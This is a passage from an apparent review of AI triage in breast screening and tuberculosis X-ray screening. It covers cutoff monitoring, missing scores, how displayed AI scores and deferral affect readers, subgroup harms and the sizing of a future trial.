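| After two years or more | Interval cancers and cancers at the next screen, by original score and route | Cancers that the scheme missed |

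The weekly figures are noisy. If a service screens 500 women a week and 60% should score below the cutoff, the observed share will vary by chance by about 4 points in either direction. A jump like the one in Aberdeen would be obvious, but detecting a drift of 3 points would take a month or more of data. Kelly and colleagues saw marked week-to-week differences in London and warn that these make drift hard to detect. Separate figures for each machine help, because an upgrade to one machine in five may hardly change the total.

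A fall in cancer detection takes even longer to notice. The same service would find about 32 cancers in three months, give or take 11, so detection could drop by a quarter without any clear signal. A full count of interval cancers takes longer still, and by then the women affected will have had their diagnoses. The weekly checks on scores are therefore worth doing, even though they don't directly measure missed cancers.

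Before starting, a programme should write down what will trigger a reset. Kelly and colleagues used two limits. The AI's recall rate could exceed the first reader's by no more than 2 percentage points, and the predicted number of arbitrations had to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. With the first cutoffs, the AI's recall rate was about 7 points above the first reader's at both services. The reset after two weeks reduced the gap to the limit at one service, but it was still more than 5 points at the other.

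For routing, the limits should apply to the share of examinations on each route. The hypothetical programme might investigate if the share below its cutoff moves more than 3 percentage points from 60% over 2,000 examinations. It should investigate falls in workload as well as rises, because a fall can mean that the scheme has become less safe. Any planned change to the AI, the machines or the ages invited should also trigger a check, even if the share has not moved. Examinations from the affected machine can have ordinary double reading until the check is finished.

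An investigation doesn't have to end in a reset. A programme that adjusts its cutoff after every unusual week will mostly be reacting to chance, and one that always restores the share to 60% may hide a real rise in cancer. A single missed cancer is a poor reason to move a cutoff, because every cutoff above the lowest score will miss some. Several missed cancers from one machine, however, would be a good reason to check that machine.

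Someone also needs the time and authority to reset the cutoffs. Before the 2023 study in Aberdeen, the vendor advised recalibrating the AI. Time and governance constraints prevented this, so De Vries and colleagues kept the old cutoffs and paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier evaluation. That difference was tolerable, but a programme can't put off machine updates indefinitely.

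### When the AI returns no score

Some examinations never get a score. In Aberdeen, an old coding error ended computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached the AI. The AI excluded 10.4% of the examinations it did receive because they fell outside its intended use. It therefore scored examinations from about 63% of eligible women. A scheme designed to remove 60% of scored examinations from radiologists' workload would have removed only 38% of all examinations there.

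Without the coding error, which could have been fixed, the scheme would have removed about 54%. The exclusions are harder to avoid. Google's system doesn't accept mammograms of women with breast implants, or mammograms with missing or extra views. In Switzerland, Blum and colleagues left out 4,256 examinations from a site whose machine was incompatible with the AI for most of the study, and the software failed on another 485 at other sites.

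An examination without a score should have ordinary double reading, as it did for the 342 women without scores in MASAI. A programme therefore has to roster enough second readers to cover a day when the software fails completely. The computer system also needs to record a missing score as missing, because storing it as zero will send the woman to the lowest-risk route.

That may be difficult where the workflow still runs on paper. Kelly and colleagues interviewed nine British screening services, and eight of them used paper to show which reading step came next. The national computer system also couldn't record the AI's results automatically at the time. Staff would have to route cases by hand, and a misplaced form would misroute a case just as a wrong cutoff would.

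### Local cutoffs for tuberculosis software

Tuberculosis programmes have the same three aims, but they learn the outcome much sooner. The AI's score on a chest X-ray determines who has a sputum test such as Xpert, which gives a result within hours. The World Health Organization has recommended this kind of software since 2021 and has published a toolkit for setting the cutoff locally.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis:

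| Cutoff | People tested | Tuberculosis found |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 92 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 98 |

The cutoff is 40 if the programme can afford only 2,500 tests, and 20 if the goal is to miss no more than 5% of cases. Lowering the cutoff from 60 to 40 takes 125 more tests for each additional person found, and lowering it from 40 to 20 takes about 417. The choice of cutoff depends on the price of a test and what else the money could buy.

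To fill in such a table, a programme has to test people below the cutoff as well as above it. If it tests only people above the cutoff, its records will show no missed cases, however many there are. The best local study gives everyone a sputum test, whatever their score, for a limited period. Testing a random tenth of the people below the cutoff is cheaper, but with a cutoff of 40, the invented programme would test 750 people this way and expect to find less than one case.

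A community screening programme could collect tuberculosis cases faster in a clinic for people with a cough, where the disease is more common. But patients who are already ill tend to show more obvious disease on X-ray, so a cutoff that catches nearly all of them may miss milder cases among people who feel well. The cutoff should be based on results from community screening, even if several districts have to pool them.

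People who have had tuberculosis before may need their own cutoff, since all the products tested in Dhaka did worse on them. Scars from an old infection can look like active disease, so a cutoff chosen for everyone may send most of this group for testing. A higher cutoff for them would reduce testing, but they are at higher risk of having tuberculosis again. A programme should raise it only if it has enough confirmed cases from this group to know how many the higher cutoff would miss.

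## Deciding what the reader is told about the routing

A cutoff based on past readings will work as planned only if radiologists keep reading as they did then. Routing can change how they read because it affects which images they get and what they know about each one in advance. A programme has some control over both, and the most control over what it tells radiologists.

### Three ways routing can change reading

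A radiologist who sees "low risk" beside a woman's name may search her images less carefully, or dismiss a faint shadow that would otherwise have led to a recall. The eye-tracking experiment described earlier suggests that even a missing mark can act as such a label. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which wrong labels also misled people. In it, 198 members of the public judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. On photographs that the AI had misclassified, they were right 41.9% of the time if they saw only its prediction, and 50.6% of the time otherwise. The experiment didn't measure how carefully they looked.

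A low frequency of cancer can have a similar effect without any label, because radiologists learn from experience how rarely they find it. Hernström and colleagues cite an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), who added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Frequency may not explain the whole difference, since the six radiologists also knew that no woman would be recalled.

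Routing can greatly change how often cancer appears in the cases a reader sees. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 160 mammograms overall, but in only 1 in 5,800 of those tagged normal. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would find a cancer among those tagged normal about once every two years.

Radiologists are partly right to be more reluctant to recall women in such a group. If a radiologist recalls women whose chance of cancer is above 3%, then at PRAIM's overall cancer rate, a finding justifies recall if it is at least 5 times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. It has to be only about twice as common for untagged mammograms, but 180 times as common for tagged ones. If a doubtful shadow is 10 times as common in women with cancer in both groups, it should lead to recall in the untagged group but not in the tagged one. A radiologist who follows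 this rule spares many healthy women further tests, but will miss some of the few cancers in the tagged group.

Removing the easy cases may tire readers. It also makes cancer more frequent among the remaining cases, which may make readers quicker to recall women. This may have contributed to the rise in recalls in the Córdoba trial, where radiologists with AI support read only examinations with raised scores and recalled about 15% of those women. However, the radiologists also saw the AI's marks, and recalls hardly changed with tomosynthesis, so a harder mix of cases can't be the whole explanation.

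A little evidence suggests that deferral makes cases feel harder. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues rated difficulty from 1 to 4, averaging 1.17 without AI, 1.20 when they saw all its predictions and 1.27 when it withheld some. The difference is small, and none of these studies measured fatigue over a working day.

### Why MASAI's radiologists saw the scores

Hernström and colleagues write that they showed radiologists the risk scores in the MASAI trial to introduce a "beneficial bias", using the effect of cancer frequency on readers. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew a mammogram came from a low-risk group, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it came from a high-risk group.

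MASAI's results fit this idea, but the radiologists saw the scores and the marks together, so the trial can't show that the scores helped.

The case against showing readers the scores is about the women whose cancers the AI scores too low. In MASAI, these women had only one reader, who knew that the score was low.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of how this could happen. A radiologist notices fine lines radiating from a lesion, which can be a sign of cancer, but drops the concern because the AI gave a low score. A biopsy later shows invasive cancer. The example illustrates the harm but doesn't show how common it is.

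Showing the scores may well improve results on average but worsen them for these women. Showing only the high scores won't prevent that harm if they appear before the reading, because radiologists will soon realise that a mammogram without a score must have scored low.

### What the German reading times can't show

In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues found a median reading time of 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for untagged ones, and 99 seconds for those that triggered a warning. The 99 seconds presumably include the second look that the warning prompts. The mean times were much longer, at 39 seconds for tagged mammograms and 67 seconds for the rest, so a minority of readings must have taken several minutes or been interrupted.

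Eisemann and colleagues conclude that the tags let radiologists allocate their time better. The radiologists may also have become careless, and the reading times fit both explanations. Normal mammograms are quicker to read even without a tag, and the AI tags the ones with the least to look at. The researchers could time readings only in the AI group, so nobody knows how long similar mammograms took without a tag. Some radiologists also read the tagged mammograms one after another, which may have been faster than switching between easy and difficult ones.

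Even a fair comparison of times would not settle the matter, because reading faster is only a problem if radiologists miss more. The more useful comparison is how many cancers they found in tagged mammograms with and without the AI, and the published counts allow a rough version of it:

| Mammograms tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
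| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6 times in 100. This is weak evidence that the tag made radiologists miss cancers, because the counts are not adjusted for who read the mammograms. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the tagged women, although a tag that made them less suspicious should have reduced recalls. Differences between the radiologists in the two groups might explain both results.

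### Telling people that the AI deferred

A scheme that defers uncertain cases must also decide whether to tell the reader that a case was deferred. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, the AI had deferred all 80 photographs, using the same kind of rule as CoDoC. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. Their accuracy was as follows (the second row is calculated from published averages):

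| | Not told of the deferral | Told of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| AI's prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral helped, possibly because they realised that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing the prediction made them less accurate. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so a correct prediction could raise accuracy less than a wrong one could lower it.

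The experiment's design put the AI's predictions at a disadvantage. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, but it had been right on nine out of ten in the practice round, so participants had good reason to trust it more than they should have. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that the specific results would hold for other data or for people with more expertise.

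In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians also saw a message that the AI was deferring to them, yet they missed more conditions than they did without AI. One difference is that they could usually see the AI's predictions for the same patient's other conditions, while Bondi and colleagues' participants saw either a whole prediction or none. A deferral message may therefore be safer when the AI gives no other advice about the case. A mammogram on which the AI has marked one breast but not the other is more like the clinicians' situation.

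Experience with decision support tools may also matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, the rate of missed conditions rose by 13 points when the AI deferred, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

### When to automate, disclose or withhold

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment offers a way to choose between these options without testing every display. It estimates a single function, *V*(*x*), which is the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing the AI give a probability of *x*. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, following the AI is right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The rule for automating a case is therefore:

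let the AI decide if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

For example, if the AI gives a 95% probability that a statement is true, and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time, the AI should decide alone.

For the remaining cases, the shape of *V* determines how much to show. Suppose people are right 85% of the time when they see 10% or 90%, but only 70% of the time when they see 50%. Merging equal numbers of the 10% and 90% cases into one "50%" message would lower people's accuracy to 70%, so they should see the exact figure. If *V* had the opposite shape, for instance because confident predictions made people stop thinking, a vaguer message could be better. In this experiment, the loss of effort mentioned earlier was too small to make hiding information worthwhile.

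Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies in a second round. Showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, but when people had to decide every case, they did significantly better with the predictions. A display with only three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, also propose grouping an AI's scores into a few bands, with boundaries chosen to suit how people respond to them.

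In this experiment, the accuracy predicted from *V* was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result for all five policies. But *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the method assumes people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's signal conveys. If a radiologist who sees "2%" reads less carefully after a long run of normal mammograms, *V* will change whenever the routing changes. The second round supports the method for fact-checking but provides little evidence about screening, where fewer than 1 in 100 cases are positive. A screening programme could still use the method, but it would have to estimate *V* from readings made under the planned routing, separately for women with and without cancer.

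### Learning what to show on each case

A system can decide case by case whether to show a piece of information. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, train a model to estimate how much the information would reduce a person's chance of error on a given case. The system shows it only where the estimated reduction is large enough. Training requires decisions on the same cases by people who saw the information and people who didn't. A hospital would already have these from the three-way comparison described earlier. If the estimates are poor, the system can do worse than one that never shows anything.

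In two user studies, the learned rule did better than letting people choose when to see the information on some tasks and about equally well on others. People seemed to follow the AI's predictions less when the predictions appeared automatically than when people asked for them. A hospital might therefore let radiologists request the score, but the study's real data were emails and everyday photographs, so this would need testing on medical images.

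In their November 2026 paper on "impressionable minds", Gao and colleagues treat what the reader sees as one of three design choices, along with when to involve a person and how to combine the person's answer with the AI's. Their model predicts the outcome of each combination of these choices, so a hospital can choose among them as the cost of a radiologist's time changes, without retraining the model.

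This approach was tested on readings from 159 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. On 65 X-rays held back for testing, the learned policy scored 0.795 for airspace opacity and 0.768 for abnormalities in the middle of the chest, where 1 is perfect. Always giving radiologists the AI's prediction scored 0.771 and 0.743. But using the AI alone would also have scored 0.768 for the second finding, so that gain did not require treating individual X-rays differently. The display varied only in whether radiologists saw the prediction, and the paper's two other tests used simulated people.

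One of those simulations also included a display that alters the AI's stated confidence to improve decisions. It raised accuracy by about one percentage point. That is too little to justify showing radiologists a false number, and they would have good reason to ignore the display once they learned that the number was altered.

A more honest approach is the reliability display mentioned earlier, from the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Its three zones indicate that a positive AI result is reliable, that a negative result is reliable, or that radiologists are advised to rely on their own judgement. Hall reports an average sensitivity of 95% with this display (the article's summary says 93%), compared with 73.3% with ordinary AI output and 61.7% without AI.

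These gains are very large and may not hold up. Sensitivity rose 33 points with no significant change in specificity, which should normally greatly improve the overall measure of how well readers separated cancers from normal cases. That measure did not change significantly, so the study may have been too small to measure these effects well. The predictive values also suggest that about half the cases were cancers, so the study couldn't show how radiologists would respond to a "reliable negative" label when nearly every case is normal. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger studies are needed.

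### Choices for a screening programme

| Choice | Evidence for it | What nobody has shown here |
|---|---|---|
| Show the score before reading | MASAI's overall result | That the score contributed to it |
| Never show the score | Experiments in which wrong AI output misled readers | How routing performs in screening with hidden scores |
| Show AI output after a first decision | Additional cancers found in PRAIM and Aberdeen | That the same output works better late than early |
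| Show a few bands instead of the exact score | The fact-checking experiment | That bands work as well when cancer is rare |
| Mix in known cancers | The 2013 experiment on cancer frequency | That this keeps readers alert under routing |

The most cautious choice is to hide the score from the first reader until they have recorded a decision. This is easy in a scheme like MASAI's, where somebody reads every mammogram. If low-scoring and high-scoring examinations stay mixed in one unlabelled list, the first reader sees the same share of cancers as before. A second reader who gets only high-scoring examinations will know that these are suspicious, but that knowledge is more likely to cause needless recalls than missed cancers.

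Recording the first decision also lets the programme see how often the AI changes a reader's mind and whether the change was right. The software should lock that decision so that readers can revise their conclusion without erasing the original. Readers may hurry through the first reading because they expect the AI to catch what they miss, so the programme should track the quality of first decisions over time.

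If the low-scoring mammograms have to be in a separate list, mixing in mammograms with known cancers could make up for how few cancers the list contains. Adding one to every 160 tagged mammograms would restore roughly the overall cancer frequency in PRAIM, for about 0.6% more reading. The added mammograms would have to come from similar machines, or readers would learn to recognise them. The computer system would also have to keep them out of real recall lists and tell the reader about each one soon after it is read.

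Known cancers would also let a programme test whether showing readers the score does harm. New cancers with low scores are too rare for this, but a programme could insert old ones that the AI had scored low and randomly show or hide the score in each session. If readers found 70% of these cancers with the score hidden and 55% with it visible, about 160 readings under each condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. Sixteen radiologists, as many as took part in MASAI, could provide these by each reading ten inserted cancers with the score and ten without it. Collecting the cancers would be harder, because PRAIM's 12 sites found only 45 in tagged mammograms in about 20 months. Several programmes would probably have to share a collection.

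## Testing whether routing harms particular groups of cases

Tests with inserted cancers can show whether a visible score misleads readers. Finding out whether a scheme already in use harms patients is harder, because its overall results show only the net effect. A programme has to follow each route separately and count the extra cancers found and the cancers missed because of it.

### Gains and losses by route

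PRAIM's published counts allow this because the AI scored every mammogram, including those in the control group. It is therefore possible to compare mammograms that had the same tag. The counts from Eisemann and colleagues give this result for the AI group:

| | Cancers found | Expected at the control group's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 20 | 36 | −16 |
| Not tagged | 1,659 | 1,327 | +332 |
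| All | 1,679 | 1,363 | +316 |

These counts ignore differences in who read the images, so the overall gain of 23% is larger than the 17.6% that remained after weighting. The possible loss of 16 cancers barely affects the total, so anyone who looked only at the total would have no reason to investigate it.

A programme can make the same table if it runs the AI on a comparison group whose readers don't see the output. It should later add interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen, because only these can show whether readers on a route with fewer detected cancers missed some or had fewer to find.

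### Explaining PRAIM's missing cancers

For mammograms tagged normal, the two groups had similar rates until the biopsy stage:

| Per 1,000 mammograms tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalled | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsied | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The worrying explanation is that the tag falsely reassured radiologists, leading them to dismiss signs of cancer. The rates of consensus meetings and recalls seem to count against this, but only weakly. About 8,000 tagged mammograms in the AI group went to consensus, nearly all for harmless findings, so leaving out 16 with cancer would not noticeably change the rates.

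The data are consistent with false reassurance of a realistic size. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers found 45% fewer of the unmarked cancers when they used the AI. The effect in PRAIM should be smaller, because often only one of the two readers had used the AI viewer. If a typical low-scoring cancer is visible to only one of two readers, as in Córdoba, an effect as strong as in the experiment would reduce the expected 36 cancers to about 25, and finding 20 would not be unusual.

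Selection could also explain the difference, if radiologists who noticed something suspicious in a tagged mammogram switched to their old software to report it. Only seven cancers would need to change groups this way to account for the whole difference. Eisemann and colleagues excluded one examination because a warning had appeared in Vara's viewer but the report came through other software, so radiologists did sometimes switch partway through.

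The biopsies suggest that the groups did differ. Of the tagged women whom radiologists recalled, 4.3% had a biopsy in the AI group and 7.4% in the control group, and a gap this large would almost never occur by chance. Perhaps the radiologists who used the AI most also recalled women for more minor findings. The tag might instead have made doctors less willing to do a biopsy. Timing could also matter, because Vara updated the AI models three times during the study and the tag may have been more reliable in the months when more radiologists used the viewer.

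The lower detection rate in the AI group could also be due to chance. It was 0.55 times the control group's rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.0.

Selection is probably at least part of the explanation, because it accounts for the biopsies as well as the cancers. But false reassurance is plausible enough to test. Eisemann and colleagues have published the anonymised records, so other researchers could compare tagged mammograms read by the same radiologists with and without the AI viewer. Follow-up would be more decisive. Tagged women in the AI group should have extra interval cancers if the tag caused radiologists to miss cancers, but not if radiologists merely reported those cancers in other software.

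### Lobular cancers in MASAI

MASAI assigned women at random, so radiologists could not choose which cases went into which group. Screening found 76 more cancers in its AI group, but one type of cancer went the other way, according to Hernström and colleagues:

| Type of cancer | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, no special type | 204 | 155 | 1.31 (1.06–1.62) |
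| Invasive lobular | 31 | 40 | 0.77 (0.48–1.23) |
| Other invasive | 35 | 22 | 1.59 (0.93–2.70) |
| In situ | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |

Invasive lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. The confidence interval for the change in lobular cancers detected with AI support runs from 52% fewer to 23% more, so the lobular figures alone are compatible with harm, benefit or no effect. The evidence that lobular cancers differ from other cancers is somewhat stronger. If AI support changed the detection of both by the same proportion, a gap this large would arise about 2 times in 100. However, the paper compares dozens of categories, so at least one gap of this size is to be expected by chance.

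Lobular cancers should still be monitored because the Spanish study of AI-supported double reading also found fewer of them, though its numbers were small too. Hernström and colleagues consider whether AI gives these cancers low scores, but the retrospective study they cite does not support this. If AI did score them low, MASAI's scheme would serve women with lobular cancer poorly, since examinations scored 1 to 7 went to a single reader, who saw no AI marks.

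Lobular cancers are also more likely than most to become interval cancers. If the scheme misses them, there should be more lobular interval cancers in the AI group. Comparing those counts would be a better test than comparing detection alone.

### Interval cancers by type, age and density

Gommers and colleagues found fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds in the AI group. The ratios and intervals below follow from their counts:

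| Interval cancers | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) |
| Stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52–1.21) |
| Non-luminal A | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49–1.08) |

Non-luminal A cancers belong to molecular subtypes with a poorer outlook than luminal A. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, describes the last row as a 27% reduction, but every interval in the table is compatible with no difference. The three rows also overlap, so they are not independent signs of benefit.

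Triple-negative cancers, one of these subtypes, show the clearest gain. Screening found 16 of 28 (57%) in the AI group and 6 of 22 (27%) in the control group, and the rest appeared as interval cancers. These numbers are small, but the difference is the opposite of what one would expect if the scheme found only slow-growing cancers.

Sensitivity for in situ cancers hardly changed. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports 90.7% with AI support (68 of 75 cancers) and 91.8% without (45 of 49). Screening found 23 more in situ cancers in the AI group, but no fewer appeared between screens (7 compared with 4). The slightly lower sensitivity isn't a sign of harm. In situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so few become interval cancers and sensitivity is high whether or not readers overlook some.

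The gain in overall sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, Hall reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI support and 60% with double reading. This group matters because dense tissue can hide a cancer. In a British cohort described in *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, women in the densest category had 27% of the interval cancers but only 11% of those found at screening.

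Breast density may also affect routing. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* found that, among women who later had interval cancers, the AI gave higher scores to the screening mammograms of those with less dense breasts. A scheme that omits the second reading at low scores could therefore omit it more often for women with dense breasts whose cancers are hard to see. MASAI's sensitivity figures suggest that women with dense breasts benefited overall, but those figures combine gains at high scores with any losses at low scores.

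To separate the two, the MASAI team has to sort the results by AI score, which it can do once it has run the AI on the control group's mammograms. Random assignment makes this comparison much fairer than PRAIM's. Kristina Lång told Allegretto that the team will test whether AI support reduced false alarms at low scores and missed cancers at high scores. A test for harm would compare missed cancers at low scores.

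There may be too few interval cancers with low scores to settle the question. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, 19 of 46 interval cancers had scored 1 to 7 at the previous screen. At that rate, about 38 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group would have had low scores, and the trial could reliably detect harm only if that number rose by about 80%. Lång's team is also checking which interval cancers were visible in retrospect. That should sharpen the comparison, because reviewers found no sign of 12 of the 19 low-scoring cancers even when they knew where to look.

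### Women over 70 in CoDoC's British test

A deferral rule can improve average performance while leaving one group worse off than under ordinary reading. Dvijotham and colleagues checked for this in the British data by age and breast density, deferring cases to a single reader. For women over 70, the AI had significantly lower specificity than the reader. CoDoC recovered much of the lost specificity by deferring more cases in this group, but it did not outperform the reader.

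CoDoC received only the AI's score, so it must have deferred more of these women because their scores fell more often in the range where readers did better overall. This gives partial protection at best. Suppose 1,000 healthy women have scores in one narrow range, and 100 of them are over 70:

| False alarms | AI | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| 900 women aged 70 or under | 20 | 30 |
| 100 women over 70 | 10 | 4 |
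| All 1,000 women | 30 | 34 |

If sensitivity is the same, CoDoC leaves this range to the AI, which causes fewer false alarms in total. The women over 70 then have 10 false alarms instead of 4. A separate rule for them would avoid this, but estimating how many cancers that rule would miss requires enough cancers in that age group. Dvijotham and colleagues write that CoDoC seems to reduce differences between groups, but they describe that analysis as preliminary.

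### From a biased model to biased people

Sending people more cases from a difficult group helps only if they read those cases well. Pesenti and colleagues showed in August 2026 how deferring a case to a person could itself make that person read it worse.

They first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the X-rays in the training set showed a pneumothorax. When the methods deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. If 1,000 patients had the same rate of disease, the 100 deferred X-rays would include 12 to 16 with a pneumothorax, compared with about 3 in a random 100. Some of this difference is desirable, since a model trained on few examples of a condition should defer those cases to a clinician. But the clinician then sees a different mix of cases from the one the hospital used to measure their accuracy.

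The galaxy experiment tested how such a change affects people. Its 226 participants each classified 150 deferred images as smooth or non-smooth galaxies. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 79% of the time when a tenth of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nine-tenths were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when they were the majority.

This is the opposite of the effect in mammography, where readers miss cancers because cancers are rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the uneven groups, the more times participants had repeated an answer, the more likely their next change of answer was to be wrong. On a list of mostly healthy women, this effect would cause needless recalls rather than missed cancers.

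Radiologists are unlikely to expect half of all mammograms to show cancer, so the rarity effect seems more relevant to screening. The participants were members of the public who received no feedback or information about the mix. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. A hospital could also give clinicians the actual proportions, especially just after a change in routing.

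### Routing designed to treat groups equally

Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, tried to build equal treatment into the router. Their system, PecMan, trains in three steps:

1. A shared network learns to read the images. Training gives extra weight to images with large errors and to groups whose errors differ most from the overall pattern.
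2. Each group, such as men and women, gets its own final layer on top of the shared network.
3. A router learns which of these models to use and whether to consult a clinician, while another network learns to combine their answers. The hospital sets the minimum share of work that the AI must do.

Earlier work by Madras and colleagues could penalise differences in error rates between groups, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it required a group label for each new patient. PecMan needs group labels only in training. On skin images, when the AI handled half the cases, about 70% of those sent to a sex-specific model went to the one for the patient's own sex. Misrouting did limited harm because each model also worked adequately on the other sex.

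Zhang and colleagues tested PecMan on skin images, mammograms and two sets of chest X-rays, comparing patients grouped by sex, age or race. They used a measure that lowers the accuracy score when results differ between groups, and averaged it over different amounts of clinician involvement. PecMan scored between 1.1 and 1.6 points higher than the best alternative on each dataset.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the clinicians in these tests by randomly flipping 2% to 8% of the correct answers, regardless of how difficult the image was. On three of the four datasets, the simulated clinicians were equally accurate for both groups. The tests therefore can't show what happens when the AI and clinicians both struggle with the same patients, as they may with patients who have dense breasts. Zhang and colleagues present the simulation as a controlled way to compare methods, not as a model of clinical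 behaviour.

PecMan can also only balance groups labelled in the training data. Women whose cancers the AI confidently scores too low have no such label and may be of any age or race. A combined fairness score is a poor way to report results, because it can improve when results for the better-served group get worse. A hospital should instead publish the number of cancer detections gained and lost in each group.

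### A trial that separates triage from marks

None of the completed screening trials described here isolates the effect of routing from that of AI marks. A trial could separate them by randomly assigning women to the two groups that MASAI had and the two it lacked:

| Group | Number of readers | AI scores and marks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Two for every woman | Hidden |
| Marks only | Two for every woman | Shown |
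| Triage only | One for most women, two for high scores | Hidden |
| Both | One for most women, two for high scores | Shown |

The AI would score every mammogram in all four groups, so that researchers could compare women with similar scores. The software version should stay the same throughout.

In the triage-only group, readers must not be able to work out a woman's score from the list her mammogram is on. Her mammogram can go into the same list as those from the group with neither, since readers see no AI output for either group. Second readers would then get all the mammograms from the group with neither and only the high-scoring ones from the triage-only group, and could not tell them apart. In ordinary use, routing would send second readers only high-scoring mammograms, so they would know that these were suspicious. Mixing the mammograms would keep that knowledge from affecting the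 trial's measurement of what happens when a second reader is removed.

The main outcome should be interval cancers. Suppose they occur in 1.7 per 1,000 women, and the trial has to rule out a rise of more than 20%, as MASAI did. To measure the effect of triage, researchers would compare the two groups that have it with the two that don't. For an 80% chance of success when triage really makes no difference, each side of the comparison needs:

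interval cancers = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ ln 1.2)² ≈ 472

women = 472 ÷ 0.0017 ≈ 278,000

The whole trial would need about 555,000 women, or 139,000 in each group. The comparison between marks and no marks uses the same women, so it needs no extra participants. By the same calculation, a trial of MASAI's size would have had only about a one in four chance of meeting its margin if the two methods were equally good. MASAI met it because the AI group had fewer interval cancers, either by chance or because of a real difference between the methods.

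Using the same women to answer both questions works best if triage has about the same effect with marks as without them. Comparing one group directly with another at the same margin would take about 1.1 million women in total. The trial would need about 2.2 million to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between the effect of triage with marks and its effect without them.

Low-scoring women need their own analysis because they are the ones who lose a reader. If they have 41% of the interval cancers, as in the tomosynthesis review, a trial of 555,000 women could rule out a rise of about a third in interval cancers among them. Ruling out a 20% rise would take about 1.3 million women. These estimates assume that the trial randomises individual women. Randomising whole clinic days would require somewhat more. The 555,000-woman trial would still be smaller than EDITH, which plans to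 include 660,000.
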